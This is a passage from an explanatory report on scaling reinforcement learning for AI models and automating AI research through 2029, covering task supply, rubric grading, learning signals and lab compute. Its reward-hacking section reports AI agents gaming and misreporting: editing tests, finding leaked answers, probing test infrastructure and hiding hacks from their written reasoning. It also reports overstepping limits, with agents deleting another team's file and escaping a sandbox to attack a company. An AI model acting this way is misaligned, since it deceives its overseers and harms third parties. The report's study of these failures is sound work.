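Software projects are the easiest source of new tasks because they contain a record of past problems and their solutions. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. It kept those that fixed a described problem and came with tests that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 21,336, less than 5%. Another pipeline, SWE-smith, introduces bugs into working code and keeps those that make an existing test fail. CodeMidas needs no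 record of past changes and no existing tests, so it can use far more code.

Labs can also make training tasks from office documents. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi trained a later model using simulated workplaces, which developers built from real files and imitation software. Agents explored these workplaces and wrote tasks with checkable grading criteria. Agents also made software tasks longer by adding requirements that affected several parts of a project. The developers then checked these software tasks for tests that were too weak or too strict.

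Models still produce many bad tasks. *SCALECUA* (2026) used AI to write more than 24,000 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, and rejected about seven of every eight. The remaining tasks were still useful, and adding those written with the help of agents' earlier attempts raised the trained model's score on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, from 64.6% to 68.7%. *CUA-Gym* (2026) reports that training in an earlier project became unstable because the model judging attempts from the screen passed some that had failed.

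Inventing a new kind of environment is harder than filling in an established template. When Zeng and colleagues asked leading models in 2025 to design environments without human help, the results had ambiguous instructions, unreliable problem generators, and checkers that could not handle the variety of answers, so they built all 400 themselves. CodeMidas's agents had more help, because the original code supplied correct behavior to test against and people had designed the procedure the agents followed.

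In self-play, a model creates its own challenges, which become harder as it improves. This worked very well for chess and Go, where the rules determine who has won. A language model has to write both the problem and the check, and a mistake in either one rewards the wrong behavior. Zeng and colleagues built their tasks by hand instead of using self-play to avoid this risk, but they did not measure how much such mistakes would have hurt their results. Running code can catch some of the mistakes, but self-play is much less useful for work where no program can check the answer.

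Finally, labs can learn from real use. Kourabi and Patel say carefully selected user data let the coding-tool companies Cursor and Windsurf train competitive models with far fewer resources than a frontier lab. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* gives Cursor's Composer as an example of a model trained around a product. Neither source measures how much the user data improved results. Users' requests would be the most direct source of the company-specific skills that Dwarkesh Patel thinks labs cannot cover in advance, but they come without correct answers to grade the model against. A user keeping the model's code is only a rough sign that the code was good.

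### Scarcity, a sudden jump or the same trend

Vladimir Nesov argued in 2025 that useful RL training tasks could be scarce. Making them might require manual work, and nobody outside the labs knew what would happen if training continued for a long time on as many tasks as people could feasibly make. RL might have to stop early, at a level set by the base model or by the supply of tasks. He thought it might even be impossible to spend $100 million on RL productively. He argued that the good results so far came from a small scale-up and depended on resources that could run out.

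Labs have since found enough tasks to go well past that point, at least in programming. At $2,400 of compute per task, $100 million pays for training on about 42,000 tasks, and public pipelines already produce tens of thousands. Spending $10 billion at the same rate would require more than 4 million tasks, or about 400,000 if each attempt were ten times as long. Longer tasks reduce the number a lab needs, but each is harder to build and may be even harder to score. Nesov's argument remains stronger for work that has no archive like GitHub for labs to convert into tasks.

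Others expected better environments to cause a sudden jump. They argued that labs had increased RL compute in 2025 but trained on poor tasks, so the real benefits would arrive once the tasks improved. Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, answered that better environments were already part of the trend, and thought they had driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He argued that a steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and that progress would have slowed without new ones. Labs that put more effort into environments would also have less for other work that was nearly as valuable.

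He expected environments to improve a great deal, and thought it plausible that labs would spend a billion dollars on them, enough to buy a million at $1,000 each. But he argued that a forecaster who extends the trend and then adds extra progress for better environments counts the same progress twice.

METR's time horizons for 2026 mostly support him. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025. If the horizon had kept doubling every 135 days, the rate Greenblatt gave for 2025, it would have reached about 38 hours in November 2026. The reported figure was about a work week, or 40 hours. Growth was therefore about as fast as in 2025, and much faster than the older trend of doubling every 196 days, which would have given 18 hours. METR changed its tasks in between, so the close match is partly luck.

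Anthropic's results fit less well, since METR found its models' capabilities advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, the AECI score rose 4.7 points while pretraining loss barely changed, from 0.250 to 0.248. Better environments may have contributed. Kourabi and Patel describe Anthropic as an aggressive buyer, and its progress sped up soon after it discussed the billion-dollar budget. But they believe OpenAI spent more on data overall, and OpenAI's progress did not speed up at the same time. Spending on tasks is therefore not enough to explain the difference, which could also come from better algorithms or help from AI agents.

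In a reply to Greenblatt, Nesov suggested that labs might need until 2026 or 2027 to do RL well, since Anthropic had needed about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's early chatbots and Google had needed longer. A late improvement at Anthropic would fit this timeline, and other labs could then see similar gains as they catch up.

Greenblatt also considered whether progress would jump once AI systems could build good environments themselves. He guessed that designing a new class of environment takes engineers a few days, so a model would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours, which he expected in about three years. He thought AI would gradually help more before then. A year after he wrote this, agents could write thousands of useful coding tasks by following a procedure that people had designed.

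## Whether success can be scored on long or hard-to-check work

Labs can use a task for RL only if they can score the attempts. Programming tasks have tests and mathematics problems have answers, but nobody knows how to write a program that recognizes a good strategy memo. Long projects are also difficult because, even when a program can check the result, a model may work for hours and get only a single pass or fail to learn from.

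### Scoring work that has no answer key

One approach is to break quality down into a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the particular task. Each criterion has a weight w, the weights add up to 1, and

reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

where each c is 1 if the attempt meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The rubric might give 0.5 for warning about bleeding, 0.3 for telling the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist first, 0.1 for suggesting an alternative and 0.1 for plain language. A blunt but clear warning scores 0.6. A polished answer that does everything except warn about bleeding scores 0.5, which is uncomfortably close.

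*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary verifiable reward is a rubric whose only criterion is a match with the known answer. The rest of the training step stays the same when the rubric has more criteria.

Experts write many of the rubrics. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, SemiAnalysis, 2025) reports that OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write the criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Another language model, the judge, then reads the task and the attempt and marks which criteria the attempt meets. A judge can also grade an answer as a whole, with or without a reference answer.

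Judges' mistakes do the most damage on hard tasks, where few attempts are good. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time about good and bad attempts alike. If half of the attempts are good, only 10% of those it passes are bad. If only a tenth are good, it passes 9 good attempts and 9 bad ones out of every hundred, so half of the attempts that training reinforces are bad. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, because a good attempt is still nine times as likely to pass as a bad one. Consistent mistakes are worse because they teach the model the wrong thing, such as writing long answers if the judge favors them.

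The older method, a reward model, learns from raters' comparisons of pairs of answers. The developer fits its scores r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons between them. This method needs no written criteria, but the reward model learns to favor the answers raters liked, which may not have been good. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's habit of flattering users (sycophancy) partly to RL on users' preferences.

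There is some evidence that judges and rubrics improve results outside mathematics and programming. In its work on "deliberative alignment", OpenAI used a judge model with a rubric to teach its models when to refuse a request. The models became safer, refused fewer harmless requests and handled unfamiliar safety situations well. But OpenAI wrote the policy that the judge applied, so grading was much easier than it would be for a business strategy.

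Other results come from training that mixes scoring methods. Alibaba trained Qwen-3 with RL in more than 20 fields, using fixed rules, judges with a reference answer and judges without one. OpenAI trained Deep Research, an agent that writes reports from web sources, partly on tasks with known answers and partly on tasks that a judge graded against a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. That supports the use of rubrics, but when training mixes methods, it is hard to tell how much of the finished model's improvement came from rubrics.

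One commenter on *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* finds that OpenAI's Sol models get better with each version at software design, which no program can grade. The commenter has heard that the main change was more RL with verifiable rewards on more varied tasks, and thinks labs routinely have models grade work against model-written rubrics. One user's impression is weak evidence, but METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations also improved over the past year, from clearly below its bar to borderline.

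Better models should also make better judges, because they can apply a rubric more carefully. Patel and AJ therefore expect progress in RL to help later RL. But a judge still has to recognize good work, and METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A lab that used models to judge such arguments might train a model to write ones that only look good.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

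Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that RL on long tasks gives a model very little to learn from. His essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail result gives on average

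H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 when p is 50% and 0.14 when p is 2% or 98%, since the result is then rarely a surprise.

In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities takes about 16 bits of information, but most tokens are fairly predictable from the text before them. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

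An RL rollout provides at most one bit of information, however long it is. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for the long reasoning of the first reasoning models, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. He guessed that agent tasks that take a person about an hour and a half use a million output tokens. The last row below extends the calculation to an even longer task. The costs are calculated at $15 per million tokens, the price Erdil and colleagues assumed.

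| Tokens per rollout | Most bits per token | Pretraining's advantage per token | Lowest cost of one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times | $0.15 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 3 million times | $15 |
| 10 million | 0.0000001 | 30 million times | $150 |

These figures assume that the model succeeds half the time. Making it reliable costs more, because a model that already passes 98% of the time gets only 0.14 bits from each rollout. If each rollout uses 10 million tokens, one bit then costs about $1,060. Ord cites Steve Newman's point that a model trained on month-long projects would get only one bit from each month of work.

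Ord's best guess for reconciling this with RL's obvious success was that RL teaches narrow skills deeply but does little for breadth. DeepMind's game-playing systems became far better than people at individual games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and its Go program could not play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised them. Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL, and he thinks a higher score on a targeted benchmark will be weaker evidence of a model's other abilities. If he is right, gains from RL might stay close to the trained tasks.

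### Why a few bits can be enough

Ord says that his count of bits is an upper limit on what a model could learn and that some bits are worth far more than others. DeepSeek's figures illustrate the second point. At 3 bits per token, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens offered DeepSeek-V3 about 44 trillion bits. R1-Zero's 5.3 million scored attempts offered at most one bit each, or one for every 8 million from pretraining. Pretraining also offered about 300,000 times as many bits per GPU-hour. Yet the bits from those attempts raised R1-Zero's AIME accuracy about fivefold.

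Many of the bits in pretraining have little value, such as those that record the exact wording of a careless comment on a website. RL can also build on what the base model already knows. If a model has 1,024 ways of approaching a problem, ten bits, or ten yes-or-no answers, are enough to identify the best one. Learning a method that the model has never seen could take far more bits. Ord's argument is therefore stronger for unfamiliar skills than for those the base model already has in some form.

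Partial scores can add information. A rubric with ten pass-or-fail criteria could in principle provide ten bits. But if the lab weights the criteria equally and adds them up, the reward has only 11 possible values and provides at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. The real figure is lower, because an attempt that meets one criterion often meets others. Ord likewise doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from partial scores. A threefold improvement would be small next to the factors in the table. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies partial scoring to agents, using experts' criteria to give them more frequent feedback.

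### Finding the steps that mattered

A long rollout also makes it hard to tell which decisions helped, which is called the credit assignment problem. Basic GRPO credits every token in a rollout equally, so the effect of a particular decision shows up only on average over many attempts.

The number of attempts needed to detect a decision's effect on the chance of success grows with the inverse square of that effect. If a decision raises the chance from about 50% to 70%, comparing about 50 attempts with it and 50 without it would usually reveal the difference. If it changes the chance by only 2 percentage points, the comparison takes about 5,000 of each, or 10 billion tokens at a million tokens per attempt. A long project contains many decisions with small effects. RL can learn about many of them from the same attempts, but it still needs a lot of data to detect effects that small.

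Step-level credit tries to score each decision. If an agent had a 60% chance of finishing before it chose a database design and a 20% chance afterward, the choice gets a score of −0.4. A lab can train a second model to predict these chances, as the PPO algorithm does. GRPO omits that model to save memory. The lab can also estimate the chances by saving the workspace at several points and running new attempts from each. With ten saved points and eight new attempts from each, averaging half the original length, scoring one rollout takes as much computation as running 40 more full-length rollouts. Each estimated chance still has a typical error of up to 18 percentage points.

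In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Lambert recalls that researchers once thought the most promising route for mathematics and code was to use models that grade intermediate steps, but scoring only the final result worked better. He is less sure this holds for very long tasks, where sparser rewards might let training alter intermediate steps in harmful ways that are hard to detect.

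Labs may not need to train on the full task. OpenAI said it trained Deep Research on tasks involving a browser and Python, with the same RL methods as o1. Lambert infers that RL made the model more dependable at the individual parts of a long job, and that the rest of its ability to do long jobs came from prompting and longer running times. If so, the model learns from short rollouts, which take little compute per bit of information. In the experiment with 1,700 expert-built coding tasks, training also improved results on tasks lasting several hours, which supports this. Training on short tasks is less likely to work for abilities that matter only over a long period, such as noticing after three days that the original plan was wrong.

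Long attempts also take up calendar time. A 90-day run has time for about 1,400 updates if each one waits for attempts that take 93 minutes, the median for Microsoft AI's software tasks, and for only 90 if each attempt takes a day. R1-Zero's training used 10,400 updates. Labs can avoid the wait by updating the model whenever some attempts finish, but many of those attempts will come from an older version of the model. Lambert lists credit assignment and learning reliably from such outdated attempts as the two main obstacles to RL on very long tasks.

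### How reward hacking limits the gains

The more a lab trains against a flawed score, the more likely reward hacking becomes. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a robot arm for raising the bottom face of a red block, intending it to stack the block on a blue one, but the arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited a program's tests to make them pass instead of fixing the program.

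A rare exploit can take over quickly. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does, while honest attempts pass 20% of the time. In each round, the lab trains the model to reproduce the mix of attempts that passed. If its honest ability stays the same, the results are:

| Round | Attempts that cheat | Measured pass rate | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
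| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% | 3% |

In real training, the model usually gets better at the task itself as well, and a lab would notice cheating this blatant. But for the first two rounds, the rising score looks like ordinary progress. A lab that can't find the flaw has to stop training early, as DeepSeek did when it limited preference-based rewards to 400 steps, and can't use more compute to keep training on that score.

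Cheating can also greatly inflate test results. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time on average but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read answers from the test's files. Instructions that forbade cheating and threatened automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though some models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that evaluators increasingly must guard against loopholes because models may have learned to exploit them during training.

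Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The UK AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### Cheating rates in late 2026

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its own comparison of 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of a task and crossing a boundary to finish it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the full range:

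| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The error ranges are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The difference between 1% and 60% is much too large to be chance. Some of the most capable models cheat least, so heavy RL doesn't have to produce a model that cheats often. According to Patel and AJ, Anthropic had already reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving its environments, clarifying its reward signals and monitoring training.

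But Gray Swan's scenarios cover ordinary tasks, and a low rate on them doesn't rule out cheating under stronger pressure. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's Kaplan has linked some recent alignment incidents to faulty training environments.

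Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading during training in rare cases (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the model's safety card on a small run outside production in which training also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A lab that punishes the visible signs of cheating may therefore end up with cheating that is harder to find.

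Researchers disagree about how far cheating learned in training spreads to other behavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training that reliably taught open models to cheat. The models also cheated on some other tasks, but the effect outside coding was limited, and the researchers found almost no other bad behavior. According to Faisal, Anthropic's research in August found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior.

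Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. The share was 94% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, and 34% among those that had seen a cheat that an AI reviewer rejected. Labs that train or run agents in large teams may therefore have to keep cheats out of the shared record as well as deny them a reward.

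### Which occupations have usable rewards

Most occupations include some work that a program can check and some that it can't. A rough division for several of them looks like this:

| Occupation | A program can check | A judge with a rubric can partly score | No usable reward yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Whether code passes tests | Readability and design | Whether the product was worth building |
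| Mathematician | Known answers and formal proofs | Clarity of explanation | Which questions are worth pursuing |
| Data-entry clerk | Text and counts taken from images | Handling of unclear forms | Very little |
| Doctor | Examination questions | Written advice | Patients' long-term health |
| Lawyer or accountant | Totals, dates and citations | Drafts and memos | Advice that only a later dispute or audit will test |
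| Manager or strategist | Very little | Whether a plan covers the required points | Whether the plan works |

The first column includes more than programming and mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists reading text in images and counting objects among the tasks with well-defined answers. Engineers can sometimes create a reward by choosing quantities to measure. Google's AlphaChip, for example, arranges the parts of a chip to reduce wire length, congestion and density. It shortened the wiring of one of Google's AI chips by 6.2%, but the engineers needed extensive experiments to decide how much weight to give each quantity.

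The middle column could change the most by 2029, because it covers a lot of office work and depends on judges that are still improving. Businesses can also define success for their own tasks. OpenAI, for example, offers a service that trains a model with a customer's own grader, which could teach some of the local skills that Dwarkesh Patel thinks labs will miss.

The last column will be the slowest to change. A company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can try it 16 times from the same starting point, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did with each of its training questions. A lab could build a simulated market and let the model try many strategies there, but it would learn what works in the simulation, including any mistakes the designers made about how customers and competitors behave.

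## AI systems doing AI research, and what labs could look like by 2029

Labs already use AI agents to help build tasks, check rewards and run training. If the agents do this well, the next model is better or arrives sooner, and it can take over more of the work. This feedback loop is the main reason to think gains from RL could speed up before 2029. In its extreme form, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems do most of the research behind their successors.

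### How better models speed up RL

Several steps of the loop involve RL directly. Agents turn existing software into training tasks, as in the CodeMidas project. Models also grade attempts that no program can check, and a better grader lets a lab train for longer before the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. Agents also watch training runs for problems and write the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI's agents monitor runs fairly well but write this code much less well. Better code could matter a great deal, because generating tokens 20% faster gives a lab up to 20% more rollouts from the same chips.

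RL trains the skills that AI research agents use most, because labs concentrate it on programming, which is much of the daily work in AI research. If those skills transfer weakly to other occupations, that would slow the automation of AI research less than the automation of other work. But research also takes judgment about which ideas to try, which is much harder to reward in training than programming.

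The loop doesn't have to produce accelerating progress. Suppose that a new generation of models takes six months to develop, that each generation makes research s times as fast, and that each further improvement takes d times as much research as the last. Every generation then takes d/s times as long as the one before:

| s | d | Months for each of five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 6, 5, 4.2, 3.5, 2.9 |
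| 1.2 | 1.2 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 6, 7, 8.2, 9.5, 11.1 |

AI helps researchers in every row, but progress accelerates only in the first. Even there, it can't accelerate for long, because training runs and safety tests take some minimum time. Finding out which row a lab is in requires measuring how fast its models are improving.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to do this at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

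METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, in the safety report for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, was about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

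The estimate is sensitive to METR's choices. Alternative analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, which would mean that a year now brings about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so comparing Anthropic with them could hide some of its real acceleration. Overall, METR thinks the pace has about doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

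METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic's models would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of twice. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Most of the acceleration so far therefore seems to come from people working with agents.

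Outsiders can't check most of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the company said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had also seen separate data on pretraining, RL and the compute used for each, which would be the most direct evidence of how much of the acceleration came through RL.

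Commentators disagree about what the redactions imply. Mowshowitz thinks METR published the part of its case that it was free to show, and that the full case is stronger. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objects that the public got a verdict without the evidence. He compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

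The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has since crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold too. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the company's factor is above or below two.

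Staff surveys are not a reliable substitute for measurement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on one. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

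### More code than experiments at OpenAI

The median researcher at OpenAI uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. At $15 per million tokens, $2,400 buys 160 million tokens, far more than anyone could read in a day. Over 250 working days, the median use comes to $600,000 per researcher, though OpenAI's own costs are probably well below its list prices.

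In September, OpenAI's research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents run, not what they discover. Eight hours spent on a failed idea add as much to the total as eight hours that lead to an important improvement.

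Output figures can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. Code output per contributor at OpenAI has risen steeply since July 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost leveled off. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Its October securities filing reported a third-quarter figure of more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the two figures are comparable, code output rose more than fivefold in a quarter, but METR's data show no sign that research sped up nearly that much.

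Experiments are closer to what a lab needs, because they show whether an idea works. But the flat number at OpenAI is hard to interpret, because the experiments may have grown larger, or agents may have helped researchers drop bad ideas before testing them.

### Why unlimited coders would still need chips

Even if agents could write any program instantly and for free, a lab comparing two RL algorithms would still have to train models with both, which would take as much chip time as before. Small tests use less compute but can mislead, as the early results on rollout length did in ScaleRL. RL experiments on agent tasks are even slower, because a single attempt can last an hour or more.

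Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's for how research labor and compute combine:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here includes the work of AI agents, and compute means the chips that run experiments. This formula is fairly generous to a lab with too few chips, because more labor always helps a good deal. A stricter one treats each project as a sequence in which 55% of the time goes to human or AI work and 45% to waiting for experiments:

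progress = 1 / (0.55/labor + 0.45/compute)

If compute stays the same, the two formulas give very different results:

| Labor multiplied by | Pace under Greenblatt's formula | Pace if the steps follow one another |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 3.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 100 | 12.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 times |

The two barely differ when labor has only doubled, so it is hard to tell from today's data which is right. By 2029 the difference could be enormous. Real labs probably fall in between, because researchers can use extra labor to design experiments that need less compute and to learn more from each one, but only up to a point.

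Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula to dispute METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration. If AI doubles the labor available, a lab should want to double its compute for experiments as well. The extra labor then multiplies the pace of progress by 1.46, and the extra compute multiplies it by 1.37, so together they double it. Labor accounts for 55% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is separate.

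This argument rests on incentives, because Anthropic has not published how much its experiment compute grew. The dispute is also partly about what it means for AI to cause the acceleration. If Anthropic added chips only because agents had made them more useful, then without the agents it would have had neither the agents' own gains nor those from the added chips, and METR's 80% could be correct. Tadepalli's lower figure is closer to what the agents would have achieved if experiment compute had followed its earlier trend, so it is more useful for forecasting a period when chips may be scarce.

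Some direct testimony suggests that compute is becoming the limit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article about Tadepalli's post, cites interviews in which Anthropic researchers said they were trying many more ideas at once and were limited by ideas and compute, but no longer by code. METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The testimony and METR's finding can both be true while a lab can still move chips into research or buy more. Anthropic's compute is still growing fast, and most of its training runs are small enough to leave a lot of capacity for experiments. If growth in chips slows in 2028 or 2029, the limit will be harder to avoid.

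### A lab in 2029

OpenAI has the clearest public plan for automating research. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

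OpenAI's agents still fail to finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, so the "direction" in that definition includes a good deal of help, even with jobs much shorter than a few days. March 2028 is OpenAI's own target, and the company has not published a method for deciding whether the target has been met.

In September, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead its research by mid-2027 and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. His projection relies on data from a short period, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

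In 2026, engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review the work of agents instead of writing code line by line. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If progress continues, the number of agents per person will grow, and reviewing their work will become a problem. Starting from 3.1 agent workdays per researcher in September 2026, and assuming that the compute needed for an hour of agent work stays the same:

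| Yearly growth in agent compute per researcher | Agent workdays per human workday, September 2029 | Time to review each agent workday |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 155 minutes |
| 2.5-fold | 48 | 10 minutes |
| Fourfold | 198 | 2.4 minutes |

The last column assumes the researcher spends all eight hours on review. Nobody can properly check a day's work in ten minutes, let alone two. A lab on either growth path would have to rely on agents to check other agents, while people review samples, disagreements and the most important decisions. Errors that the checking agents share with the working agents would be the hardest to catch.

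Training tasks create a similar problem. $10 billion of RL compute could require roughly 4 million tasks, and spending an hour auditing each one would take about 2,000 people a full year. By 2029 a large lab could plausibly employ hundreds of people to design environments and search them for exploitable flaws, with agents doing most of the routine checking. If RL mainly improves models on tasks similar to the ones they trained on, the lab would also need specialists in every occupation it wanted to automate, and the environment team could become one of its largest departments.

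Labs also already use models that the public can't. In November, an unreleased Anthropic model was about 7 AECI points ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best released model with a published score. At Anthropic's recent pace, that is a lead of about two months. If progress became twice as fast and a lab kept the same release delay, the gap in ability between its internal and public models would double too. Peter Wildeford, also quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that companies can run the same model with far more compute than ordinary users can, perhaps 10,000 times as much. If a model keeps improving with very large compute budgets, a lab's researchers could see new abilities some time before outsiders do.

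A lab has to divide its chips among experiments, training runs and customers. SemiAnalysis projects that at the end of 2026, 38% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute will go to everything other than pretraining, post-training and RL, presumably mostly to serving customers. Running research agents still costs much less than running the experiments they set up. A thousand researchers at the median of $2,400 a day would use $600 million of AI a year at list prices, about 3% of what OpenAI expected to spend on research compute in 2026.

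As agents improve, chips become more valuable to a lab both for running experiments and for renting to customers, who want the same agents. A lab that expects rapid self-improvement might accept slower revenue growth and put more chips into research. One that has to pay for its data centers out of current sales might rent more of its chips to customers. How labs divide their chips in 2029 will therefore depend on investors as well as on what the models can do.

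### Proposals to slow down

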